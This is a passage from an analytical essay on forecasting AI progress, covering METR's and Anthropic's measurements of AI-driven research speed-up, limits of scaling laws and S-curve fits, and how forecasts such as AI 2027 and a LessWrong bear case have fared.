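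An acceleration could also remain narrow. To speed up AI research, AI needs only the skills that improve algorithms, and these are often easy to score because researchers can measure whether a program trains faster. A laboratory's models could therefore improve quickly at programming, mathematics and optimisation but slowly at management or medical judgement. Cunningham's team considers this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all skills, but allows that progress could spill over into other skills, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to learn from far less data.

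In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert expects frictions like these to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He thinks that models will become central to AI development but that adding more agents and compute to a problem will produce more repetition and waste.

### What the laboratories have measured

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic published an index of how much of its research AI carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates,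 and none was at AL5.

This is a large change in six months, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Even if the 26% were a share of all working time and Claude had cut that time to zero, the other 74% would have taken as long as before, so research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky.

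OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Its next goal is to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

The best evidence on speed comes from outside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal benchmark scores, compute records and staff interviews, and is the source of the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates an overall speed-up of about twofold relative to March 2024 to October 2025, but the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. It attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls this share very uncertain. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people.

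Together, the 1.9 and the 80% imply that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. By the formula 1/(1 − s), a loop with a little over 40% of the required strength would eventually produce that speed-up. The full effect would take years to build up, so reaching 1.7 in one year suggests a stronger loop. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic also runs about 30,000 research and engineering agents at once. If the company had to keep adding compute for such agents to get the speed-up, part of the speed-up came from an outside input, which would suggest a weaker loop.

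Staff estimates of their own productivity gains are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put the gain from their best internal model at about 12-fold, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence. In May, it had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions (METR, 2026). Even if the 12-fold gain in labour is accurate, the speed-up could be only twofold, because in the first row of the table on experiments, 12 times the labour gives 1.8 times the output.

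Published estimates of the speed-up have risen quickly. Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and at 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR then estimated 1.9, but its figure is higher than the previous one because it includes unreleased models, so the increase doesn't show that the pace itself kept rising. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

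METR says its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Further automation could also raise the pace. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in this.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a report of rapid progress might appeal to investors. But METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed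 with many of the findings and promised the company's own analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Naam had concluded in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In that case, AI would eventually make progress only 11% to 25% faster, which is hard to reconcile with what METR found at Anthropic six weeks later. He didn't have the data on unreleased models, and he warned that forecasters, possibly including himself, had repeatedly underestimated AI progress. His broader conclusion has held up better, because even a twofold speed-up is compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself, and we can't tell from METR's index whether progress on messier work has sped up as well.

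### Learning on the job

AI might also improve by learning from the work it does for customers. Current models mostly stop learning when training ends. A new employee learns a company's software, habits and unwritten rules within months, while a model may have to reread the same notes for every task.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, considers this the main missing ability. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a particular kind of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do that, but every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and most jobs include many such small tasks. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each task. Companies also put effort into teaching models to use browsers and spreadsheets, which Patel takes as a sign that they don't expect models to learn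 such things by themselves soon.

He expects later progress to come mainly from this kind of learning. Many copies of a model would work in ordinary jobs, and the developer would combine what they learned into one model that all of them could use. Better models would attract more customers and so gain more experience. In Cunningham's framework, this is a loop through data instead of algorithms. It would improve skills that the research loop might miss, because the experience would come from ordinary jobs.

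But Patel doesn't expect this to become a runaway process. He argues that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal and the next thousand less. Suppose a useful lesson comes up in one job out of 10,000. After 1,000 jobs, there is about a 10% chance that at least one copy has encountered it, and after 100,000 jobs it is almost certain. After that, the copies would mainly learn rarer lessons. If the returns to deployment were log-linear, a developer would have to multiply the number of working copies by the same factor every year to keep improving at a constant rate.

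Patel also thinks the ability to learn on the job will arrive gradually. He expected companies to release early versions in 2026, but human-level versions to take another five to ten years. Competitors would copy each advance, as they have before, so no company would get far ahead.

He finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability. A commenter on the essay replies that the researcher wouldn't need to learn like a person. In the commenter's view, AI that did all the programming and helped to design and analyse experiments could compress the remaining 5 to 15 years of ordinary research into one to three. Faster programming would shorten the wait much less if experiments need scarce compute, as discussed above.

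The commenter's other objection is that a large group of AI agents could learn quickly even if each one learned slowly. The group might notice that customers need a certain skill, build practice tasks for it and train the next model on them. The model might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it. This approach could work for bookkeeping or customer service, where there are many similar cases and the results are soon clear. It would not work for winning a war, as the commenter concedes, because there are too few wars for the copies to learn from.

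## Why a curve fitted to one training method can fail on the next

If AI-assisted research or learning on the job becomes the main source of progress, forecasters will have little data on it at first and will be tempted to extend curves from pretraining and reinforcement learning. That can work, as the ECI kept rising when developers moved to reasoning models. But an extended curve can go wrong because it describes only one experimental set-up, because it combines several causes and one of them runs out, or because other curves also match the past.

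### Scaling laws depend on the set-up

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but users care about how well a model does particular tasks. Developers who want to predict a task score from small, cheap models often assume a relationship such as

y = a·exp(c·x) + b,

where y is the score, x is the model's loss on a "validation" text that it did not train on, and a, b and c are constants that they fit to the small models.

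*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling, and sorted them by how scores changed as loss fell. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) followed the expected pattern. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, were noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat until a sudden improvement. In the last case, the small models' scores show no sign of the improvement.

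The curves also depended on the validation text, which is used to measure a model's loss. Some of the models had trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a different collection. When the validation text came from C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations. When it was code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to do much better at a given loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the same switch reversed which group looked better. The models and their answers were the same each time, so these differences came only from the loss values on the horizontal axis.

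Small differences in testing can also change the pattern. Two research projects shared ten tasks, and Lourie and colleagues show three on which the trends differed. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in one project, which offered fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in the other. BoolQ showed no trend in one project because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses, which reflects a shortage of data rather than a failure of the scaling law. The study covers only current practice, and better ways of measuring may make more tasks predictable. Averages over many tasks are already much smoother, so an index such as the ECI is safer to extrapolate than a single benchmark.

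In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how much forecasts worsen when the training set-up changes. They fitted S-shaped curves linking loss to task accuracy, then used them to predict accuracy in new training runs. They made the test easier by giving the curves the true future loss, but the errors were still about four times as large on models with a different design, training text and size as on repeats of familiar runs with a new random seed.

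A small neural network had an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the curves. Unlike the curves, it received the task scores from the first 20% of each new run. A version that received no information about loss still beat the curves on nine of the ten benchmarks in the main comparison. This suggests that a few early results from the new set-up can be more useful for prediction than knowing its loss exactly, although the network was also more flexible than the curves.

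Some relationships between pretraining compute and benchmark scores do hold for later models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of publicly available models that developers had trained further after pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, it estimated the score that only the top 2% of models should exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute, then checked the estimate on models from the following months. On four benchmarks, no more than about 4% of the newer models exceeded it. On hard mathematics problems, however, newer models kept outscoring older ones with the same pretraining compute.

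This test was fairly easy, because it looked only a few months ahead and stayed within the range of compute that the older models covered. But forecasters can use it to detect when a curve is out of date. If they expect 2% of new models to exceed the line and 10% do, the training recipe has probably improved, and they need to refit the curve.

### A trend over time has several causes

Of the nearly 20 points that the ECI gains each year, about 10 come from growth in training compute and the rest from better algorithms. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, its contribution would drop to about 6 points. If algorithms then added 14 points instead of 10, the ECI would keep rising at the same rate, and a chart of scores against release dates would not show that progress now depended more on algorithms.

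Anthropic's speed-up may be such a change, because METR attributes most of it to AI. A forecast for the company therefore depends more than before on whether AI can keep making researchers more productive.

The METR chart has the same weakness. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus argues that much of the recent gain probably came from code interpreters, checking programs and better harnesses, not from larger models. He gives no breakdown, but the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra show that a harness can make a very large difference. Users benefit just as much from such gains, but a forecaster would need to know how many more are left.

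Greater spending can also be an unnoticed cause of a trend, such as the rise in agents' success rates on OpenAI's internal research tasks. OpenAI reports that by October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Researchers may have been running more tasks, spending more on each, or both. If spending more per task accounts for much of the improvement, the trend can't continue for long, because growth of 62% a month would bring spending to nearly $800,000 a day per researcher within a year.

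Forecasters can learn more if they say which cause of growth they expect to run out. An early-2026 forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The doubling time reported in November 2026, 3.6 months, still equals tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, but the forecast has another year to run.

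### Several curves can fit the same past

The lower part of an S-curve, or sigmoid, looks very much like an exponential, which matters for interpreting METR's time-horizon data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 preprint, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a single sigmoid to the 50% time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where the yearly gain stops growing and begins to shrink, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid, but found an inflection far in the future.

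The preprint's other model has separate S-curves for base models and for reasoning:

h = γ1 · b(d) · (1 + γ2 · r(d)).

Here h is the time horizon and d is the release date. The sigmoid b describes the base model, and the sigmoid r describes reasoning (r is zero for models that don't use it). The constants γ1 and γ2 set how much each contributes. The two parts multiply because reasoning helps more when the base model is good. In the fitted model, base capabilities reach their inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. On this account, growth looked exponential because reasoning took over just as gains from base models were slowing.

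Both S-curve models fit the data more closely than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 for the single sigmoid and 204 for the two-part model, compared with 340 for the exponential. But Ge and colleagues warn that these errors are in-sample, measured on the same 15 models used to fit the curves. A curve with more adjustable constants can fit past data more closely without predicting any better. The exponential has two such constants, the single sigmoid three and the two-part model six.

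The error measure also favours the single sigmoid. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the preprint fitted its sigmoid by minimising errors in the horizon itself, which is also how it scores the comparison. On that measure, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts 900 times as much as a 10% error on a four-minute horizon, so the winner is mainly the curve that best fits the last few models. The preprint presents its curves as plausible alternatives rather than forecasts, and calls for a comparison once new data arrive.

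Some of those data now exist. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which this one reached in June 2025. Its value then must have been below 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5's horizon on METR's original task suite in August, so its ceiling was at most about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, scored 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Although the sigmoid had by far the best fit, its ceiling was below the horizon of a model that was already public when the preprint appeared.

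METR changed its task suite in January 2026, so the curves must be adjusted before they can be compared with later models. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 56% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The table raises both S-curve ceilings by 56%, the larger of the two increases, which favours the S-curves. The two-part curve's ceiling is a rough estimate based on its level in June 2026, about six hours on the old suite. Reasoning could at most double that, and the base model had little growth left. The exponentials start from Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes on the new suite and use METR's three doubling times.

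| Curve | 50% horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 7 hours at most |
| Two-part model | about 20 hours at most |
| Exponential, doubling every 196 days | 15 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 131 days | 24 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 89 days | 48 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours |

The fastest exponential came closest, but the reported figure is second-hand and comes from yet another version of the suite. Measurements of the best models are also very uncertain. Cotra (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Timothy Lee (*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026) concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

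Even allowing for that much noise, the single sigmoid is hard to defend. The two-part model did better, since its ceiling is above what METR's long-run exponential implied for September. It may have the right shape but the wrong dates, in which case a new fit would move the inflection later. But a forecaster who moves the inflection after every new record is no longer making a prediction, so a useful S-curve forecast has to state its ceiling in advance.

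### How quickly forecast errors grow

Even a scaling law of the right shape becomes less reliable the further it is extrapolated beyond the pilot runs. Suppose excess loss, the loss above its floor, falls as C^−0.18, where C is compute, and the estimated exponent is off by 0.01. At 100 times the compute of the largest pilot run, the forecast of excess loss is off by about 5%, the same as misjudging compute by 30%. At 10,000 times, it is off by 10%, the same as misjudging compute by 70%.

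Errors of that size are manageable for a developer who keeps using one training method. But Zhao and Ren stress that an exponent describes only the family of models it came from, over the range that researchers measured. A new training method can change both the curve's slope and its floor, and researchers can't tell from the pilot runs how much either would change.

For trends over time, there is a long record from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

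y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, costs continue from wherever each shock left them, so the shocks accumulate, whereas in an ordinary trend line a surprisingly good year has no effect on later ones.

To forecast τ years ahead, the method starts from the latest cost and adds τ times the average of the past m yearly changes. The expected squared error is

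K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m).

The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from not knowing the true drift. The second term eventually dominates because it grows with the square of the distance. The fraction allows for uncertainty about K and matters mainly when m is small (the formula only works when m is above 3).

Transistor costs, for example, fell by about 39% a year over 38 years (μ = −0.50, K = 0.24). At that rate, they would fall about 148-fold in ten years. The table shows the typical factor by which this forecast would be too high or too low.

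| Years ahead | Typical error with 37 past changes | Typical error with 5 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 10 | 2.4 times | 6.4 times |

With 37 past changes, the ten-year forecast is a fall of between roughly 60-fold and 360-fold. With five, the range widens to between 23-fold and 950-fold. Throwing out older data because the training method has changed may still be the right choice, since old data can be misleading, but it leaves fewer past changes to forecast from and makes long forecasts much less certain. METR's fast trend since 2024 rests on less than three years of data.

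Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast started from a past date and used only the previous five changes. The errors grew about as expected once the model allowed for shocks that partly carry over into the next year. The data included several clear breaks in trend, but they were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is some of the best evidence for extending trends without a detailed theory of what drives them.

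The test may overstate how well forecasts would work for a technology that could stall. The study began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting in 1970 could not have known which ones to drop. Faster-improving technologies also tended to be noisier. DNA sequencing, the fastest in the sample, had a K of 0.83, more than three times the figure for transistors. AI time horizons are growing faster still, so there is little reason to expect them to be unusually predictable.

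Plotting progress against inputs instead of dates doesn't remove the problem. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. The two usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. This suggests that when AI forecasts based on release dates and on compute agree, they should not count as independent evidence.

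### Successive S-curves can make a smooth trend

The best reply to these warnings is that long trends have continued even though individual methods have always levelled off. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, notes that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, held for more than 50 years. Chip makers replaced their transistor designs and manufacturing techniques several times during that period. An engineer who correctly identified the limits of one technique could still have been wrong about the trend.

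In this invented example, each training method adds 2 ECI points in its first year, 6 in its second, 6 in its third, 2 in its fourth and none after that. Developers normally start using a new method every two years. The table shows the total yearly gain from all methods, depending on when the method due in year 3 arrives.

| Year | Next method on time | One year late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
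| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the first column, every method follows an S-curve, yet the total is linear. A one-year delay causes a dip that leaves the score 8 points lower than it would have been, and progress then returns to its old pace. The scores at the end of year 2 are the same in all three cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart by fitting a curve, but someone who knew whether the next method was already working in the laboratory could.

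Ge and colleagues prove a related result for S-curves that are multiplied together. Each method's contribution grows exponentially long before its inflection point and almost stops growing long after it. The overall growth rate therefore depends on how many methods have not yet levelled off. With a fixed list of methods, growth slows as each one passes its inflection point, and stops after the last. To keep the rate constant, developers need a new method for every old one that levels off. The preprint describes METR's exponential as a prediction that developers will keep finding new methods, which is reasonable given the past decade but not guaranteed.

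Moore's law held through many changes of technique, so a change of training method is not enough reason by itself to expect AI progress to slow. The comparison is a weaker reason to expect the trend to continue. People cite Moore's law because it lasted, and modern language models have been through only one clear change of method, from pretraining to reinforcement learning and reasoning.

The trend did not hold through that change either, because progress sped up. Based on the growth rates in the forum post, extending the pre-2024 pace would have predicted a ninefold increase in the time horizon over the next two years. The actual pace implied a hundredfold increase, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 11. This is the only large case so far, and a new method can also slow progress.

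### When extending a trend is justified

The most valuable evidence is measured gains from a successor method before the old one levels off, preferably at several scales, so that forecasters can see whether the new method keeps improving with more compute or effort. AI-assisted research meets this standard at least partly, given METR's findings at Anthropic. Learning on the job does not meet it yet, because nobody has shown how quickly a model improves as more copies of it work in ordinary jobs.

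The inputs also have to keep growing throughout the forecast period, and a new method may need different inputs, such as well-scored tasks for reinforcement learning or spare compute for automated experiments. Plans for data centres are a rough guide to compute growth up to about 2028 and a much weaker one after that.

Finally, the curve should have predicted data not used to fit it, and those data need to resemble what is being forecast. Leaving out a few random models from the same years tests very little, because their results can be estimated from nearby models on the chart. For a forecast about next year's models, a better test is to fit the curve to older models and predict newer ones, as Zhang's team did. If the forecast spans a change of method, the test must also span one. METR's older trend fails that test because it predicted much slower progress after 2024 than actually occurred.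 The faster trend has done well so far, but only over a few months and with the same main methods.

A forecast that extends current trends by a year is fairly reliable. A forecast to 2030 depends on inputs that companies have not yet secured, and probably on a training method that nobody has yet shown to work, so its range should be much wider than the fitted curve alone would give.

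## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

To score a published forecast, we need to know when the forecaster made it, what method they used, what quantity they predicted, and how far off they were. The ECI is a good place to start because its scale covers both pretraining and reasoning models.

### The ECI sped up in 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate depends on the endpoints. It is 18 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, because that period includes a jump of about 12 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1.

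Ho and colleagues tested how well a simple forecast would have predicted scores through this change. They fitted a straight line to the record scores available at the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. The line predicted scores that were slightly too low. The researchers had deliberately chosen the worst moment for such a forecast, just as reasoning models arrived. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

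A forecast based only on the slow growth before April 2024 would have had a larger error. That growth was 0.352 units a year on the study's scale, where one unit is about 24 ECI points. Extending it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score gives 2.22 for August 2025, but GPT-5 scored 2.65. The forecast would have been about 10 ECI points too low, equal to seven to eight months of progress at the new pace.

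In late 2025 the team also made a real forecast by extending the long-run trend of 0.55 units (about 13 ECI points) a year to October 2028. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150, that trend implies 164 for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166, and 166 for November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The forecast was therefore 2 points too low in September and 8 too low in November. Up to 3 points of the November gap may come from Epoch AI's refit, which raised Astra's score to 169 between the two months.

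### Did reasoning models cause the speed-up?

Ho and colleagues used a program to estimate when the trend broke, and the result was April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. Capability grew 1.95 times as fast after the break, just short of the twofold threshold the team had set for a detection. The method is also prone to false alarms. On simulated data with no acceleration, it still found one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time in the worst conditions.

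The speed-up is now less likely to be a false alarm, since the faster pace has continued for about a year beyond the study's data. Its exact start date is less certain. If the program has to fit two straight lines that meet, a sudden jump in late 2024 can lead it to place the break earlier than the jump.

The scores of individual models suggest that reasoning contributed to the faster progress. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, scored 1.67 on the study's scale, and GPT-4.5, released nearly a year later, scored 2.09. Neither reasons at length before answering. Progress without reasoning was therefore about 0.43 units a year, a little faster than the old rate of 0.352 but well below the new rate of 0.689. When GPT-4.5 came out, the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini already scored about 0.2 units higher.

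On these figures, reasoning models probably caused most of the speed-up, and something else had already raised the pace a little. The comparison is rough because it uses only a few models, and one of them, GPT-4.5, was unusually large. AI assistance with research probably doesn't explain a change in early 2024, because the tools were still weak then.

### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all programming at a leading company at the start of 2027 and improves itself to superintelligence within the year. The scenario contains many numerical predictions, and in February 2026 *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) scored those for 2025. It calculated a pace for each prediction, where 50% means progress was half as fast as predicted.

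Their overall result was about 65%, which they got by averaging over categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group later put its overall figure at about 75% too.

The grades cover only 2025, but some of the scenario's figures for the end of 2026 are already nearly settled. In the table, the figure for AI's effect on research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, and the time horizon is the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra from an earlier section.

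| Quantity | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, 2026 | $55 billion | over $65 billion (Anthropic, July) |
| Leading company's valuation, 2026 | $2.5 trillion | about $1.4 trillion (sought by OpenAI, September) |
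| Speed-up of AI research from AI, end of 2026 | 1.9-fold | about 1.7-fold (Anthropic, October) |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | about 3 working weeks | about 4 hours |

Revenue grew faster than predicted, though Reuters cites a single source for Anthropic's figure. The 80% time horizon is far behind the predicted three working weeks (120 hours). Even if it doubled every 3.6 months, it would take about a year and a half to get there from four hours. At the end of 2025, progress on this measure had seemed on schedule, at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's model. But the group had also published a graph with a faster curve, which contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times the pace of that curve. The predicted curve steepens over time, so a good result in the first year was weak evidence for it.

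By contrast, the research speed-up got a very poor grade in February, with a pace of 17%. A reply on Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the scenario's authors, explains that this was mostly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the starting level. The group wrote the scenario before METR published the study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, so its original estimate for early 2025 was too high.

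Suppose a forecaster predicts a rise from 1.2 to 1.4, then learns that the true starting level was 1.0. If the level rises to 1.2, the gain is as large as predicted, but there is no progress when measured from the original estimate of 1.2. By October, METR's figures for Anthropic implied a speed-up close to the scenario's target of 1.9, so the prediction that looked like the scenario's worst failure may turn out to be one of its better ones. However, the scenario's figure is for software research in general, while METR measured how fast benchmark scores rose, and METR's range is wide.

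### How the dates moved

The group calculated that, at 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the same calculation gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. When the group allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, its estimate moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In February 2026, the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of 2029 for full coding automation, and his co-author Eli Lifland had one in the early 2030s. Both forecasts are later than the scenario's dates, and both had moved later during 2025. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Slower progress than in the scenario therefore counts directly against that early median, and less clearly against the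 later forecasts.

The group has since changed its method as well. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) bases forecasts on revenue, time horizons and how much AI speeds up coding. It gives coding speed-up the most weight, partly because it is easier to say what speed-up an automated coder would bring than what revenue or time horizon it would have. The drawback, which the group acknowledges, is that time horizons are easier to measure. The group also had to revise its starting level for research speed-up.

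### Experts, enthusiasts and the crowd

Expert panels have tended to underestimate AI progress, the opposite error from that of *AI 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. It has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

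The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports the panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

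Nobody can score those dates yet. The benchmark errors suggest the dates may be too late, but only if benchmark scores are a good guide to AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks but think human-level AI is decades away, because they believe benchmarks miss what matters. It gives this as a major difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. However, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores.

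The forecasters in that survey, who made their predictions around the end of 2024, overestimated progress on benchmarks. They forecast a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, but the actual best was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. The Planned Obsolescence blogger took the same survey and made the same two mistakes. She notes that the usual view is the opposite, that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate practical value.

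Some of the difference is probably due to who takes part. A survey for people who follow AI closely will attract more optimists about AI progress than a panel of invited experts. It would therefore be a mistake to raise every benchmark forecast just because expert panels' forecasts have been too low.

Forecast dates for AGI have mostly moved earlier over the long run. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes two large surveys of AI researchers held a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The dates for these two similar-sounding goals were still 69 years apart in the later survey, and rewording a question can move the answer by 10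 to 15 years.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, shifted similarly and then partly reversed. According to Sarma and colleagues, the estimated time until general AI had fallen from about 50 years to about five by 2025. In July 2026, the site's forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032, about two years later than the 2025 estimate implied. Its forecast for a weaker form of general AI was August 2028.

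A forecast date can move later without forecasters becoming more pessimistic. Someone who sees a 10% chance of AGI every year will always have a median forecast between six and seven years away. If a year passes without AGI, their date becomes a year later even though their view hasn't changed. This effect alone could account for much of the recent change on Metaculus.

### A forecast of stagnation

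*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) is one of the most detailed forecasts of a slowdown. It was published in March 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common topic. Ruthenis argued that language models solve problems close to their training data but lose track in long, complicated work. He expected more training to raise their scores but change little about what they could do on their own. He based this mainly on reasoning about how the models work, supported by his own experience of using them.

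| Claim in March 2025 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 will improve less on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 did on GPT-4 | Wrong for the model OpenAI released |
| FrontierMath will probably fall by the end of 2025, but might last for years | The hardest part fell in September 2026 |
| Reinforcement learning won't generalise far beyond work that is easy to check | Partly supported |
| By the end of 2025, other views of AI progress will have lost their plausibility | Wrong |
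| In the 2030s, language models will still be only tools | Open |

Ho's scores allow a direct test of the first claim. GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 higher than GPT-4, a gain that took nearly two years. GPT-5 scored 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5 about six months later.

Ruthenis was thinking of a model with far more pretraining compute than GPT-4. He suspected that OpenAI would instead give the name GPT-5 to a combination of its existing models, and the AI Futures Project thinks GPT-5 probably does share a base model with GPT-4o. His claim about the returns to pretraining is therefore still untested, but he was wrong to expect that OpenAI's next flagship would be a smaller step.

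The sceptic was too optimistic about how soon AI would master FrontierMath. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark's hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, nine months after the date he thought most likely. He also thought the benchmark might last for years, which now looks wrong for that tier. He had added that his remaining predictions might no longer hold if AI solved mathematics as a whole, but saturating a benchmark falls well short of that.

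The claim about reinforcement learning has held up better. It fits the poor results in METR's latest tests on tasks that needed judgement, and the mixed effects of training models on mathematics alone. But the claim allows for "some transfer", with no threshold for how much would refute it.

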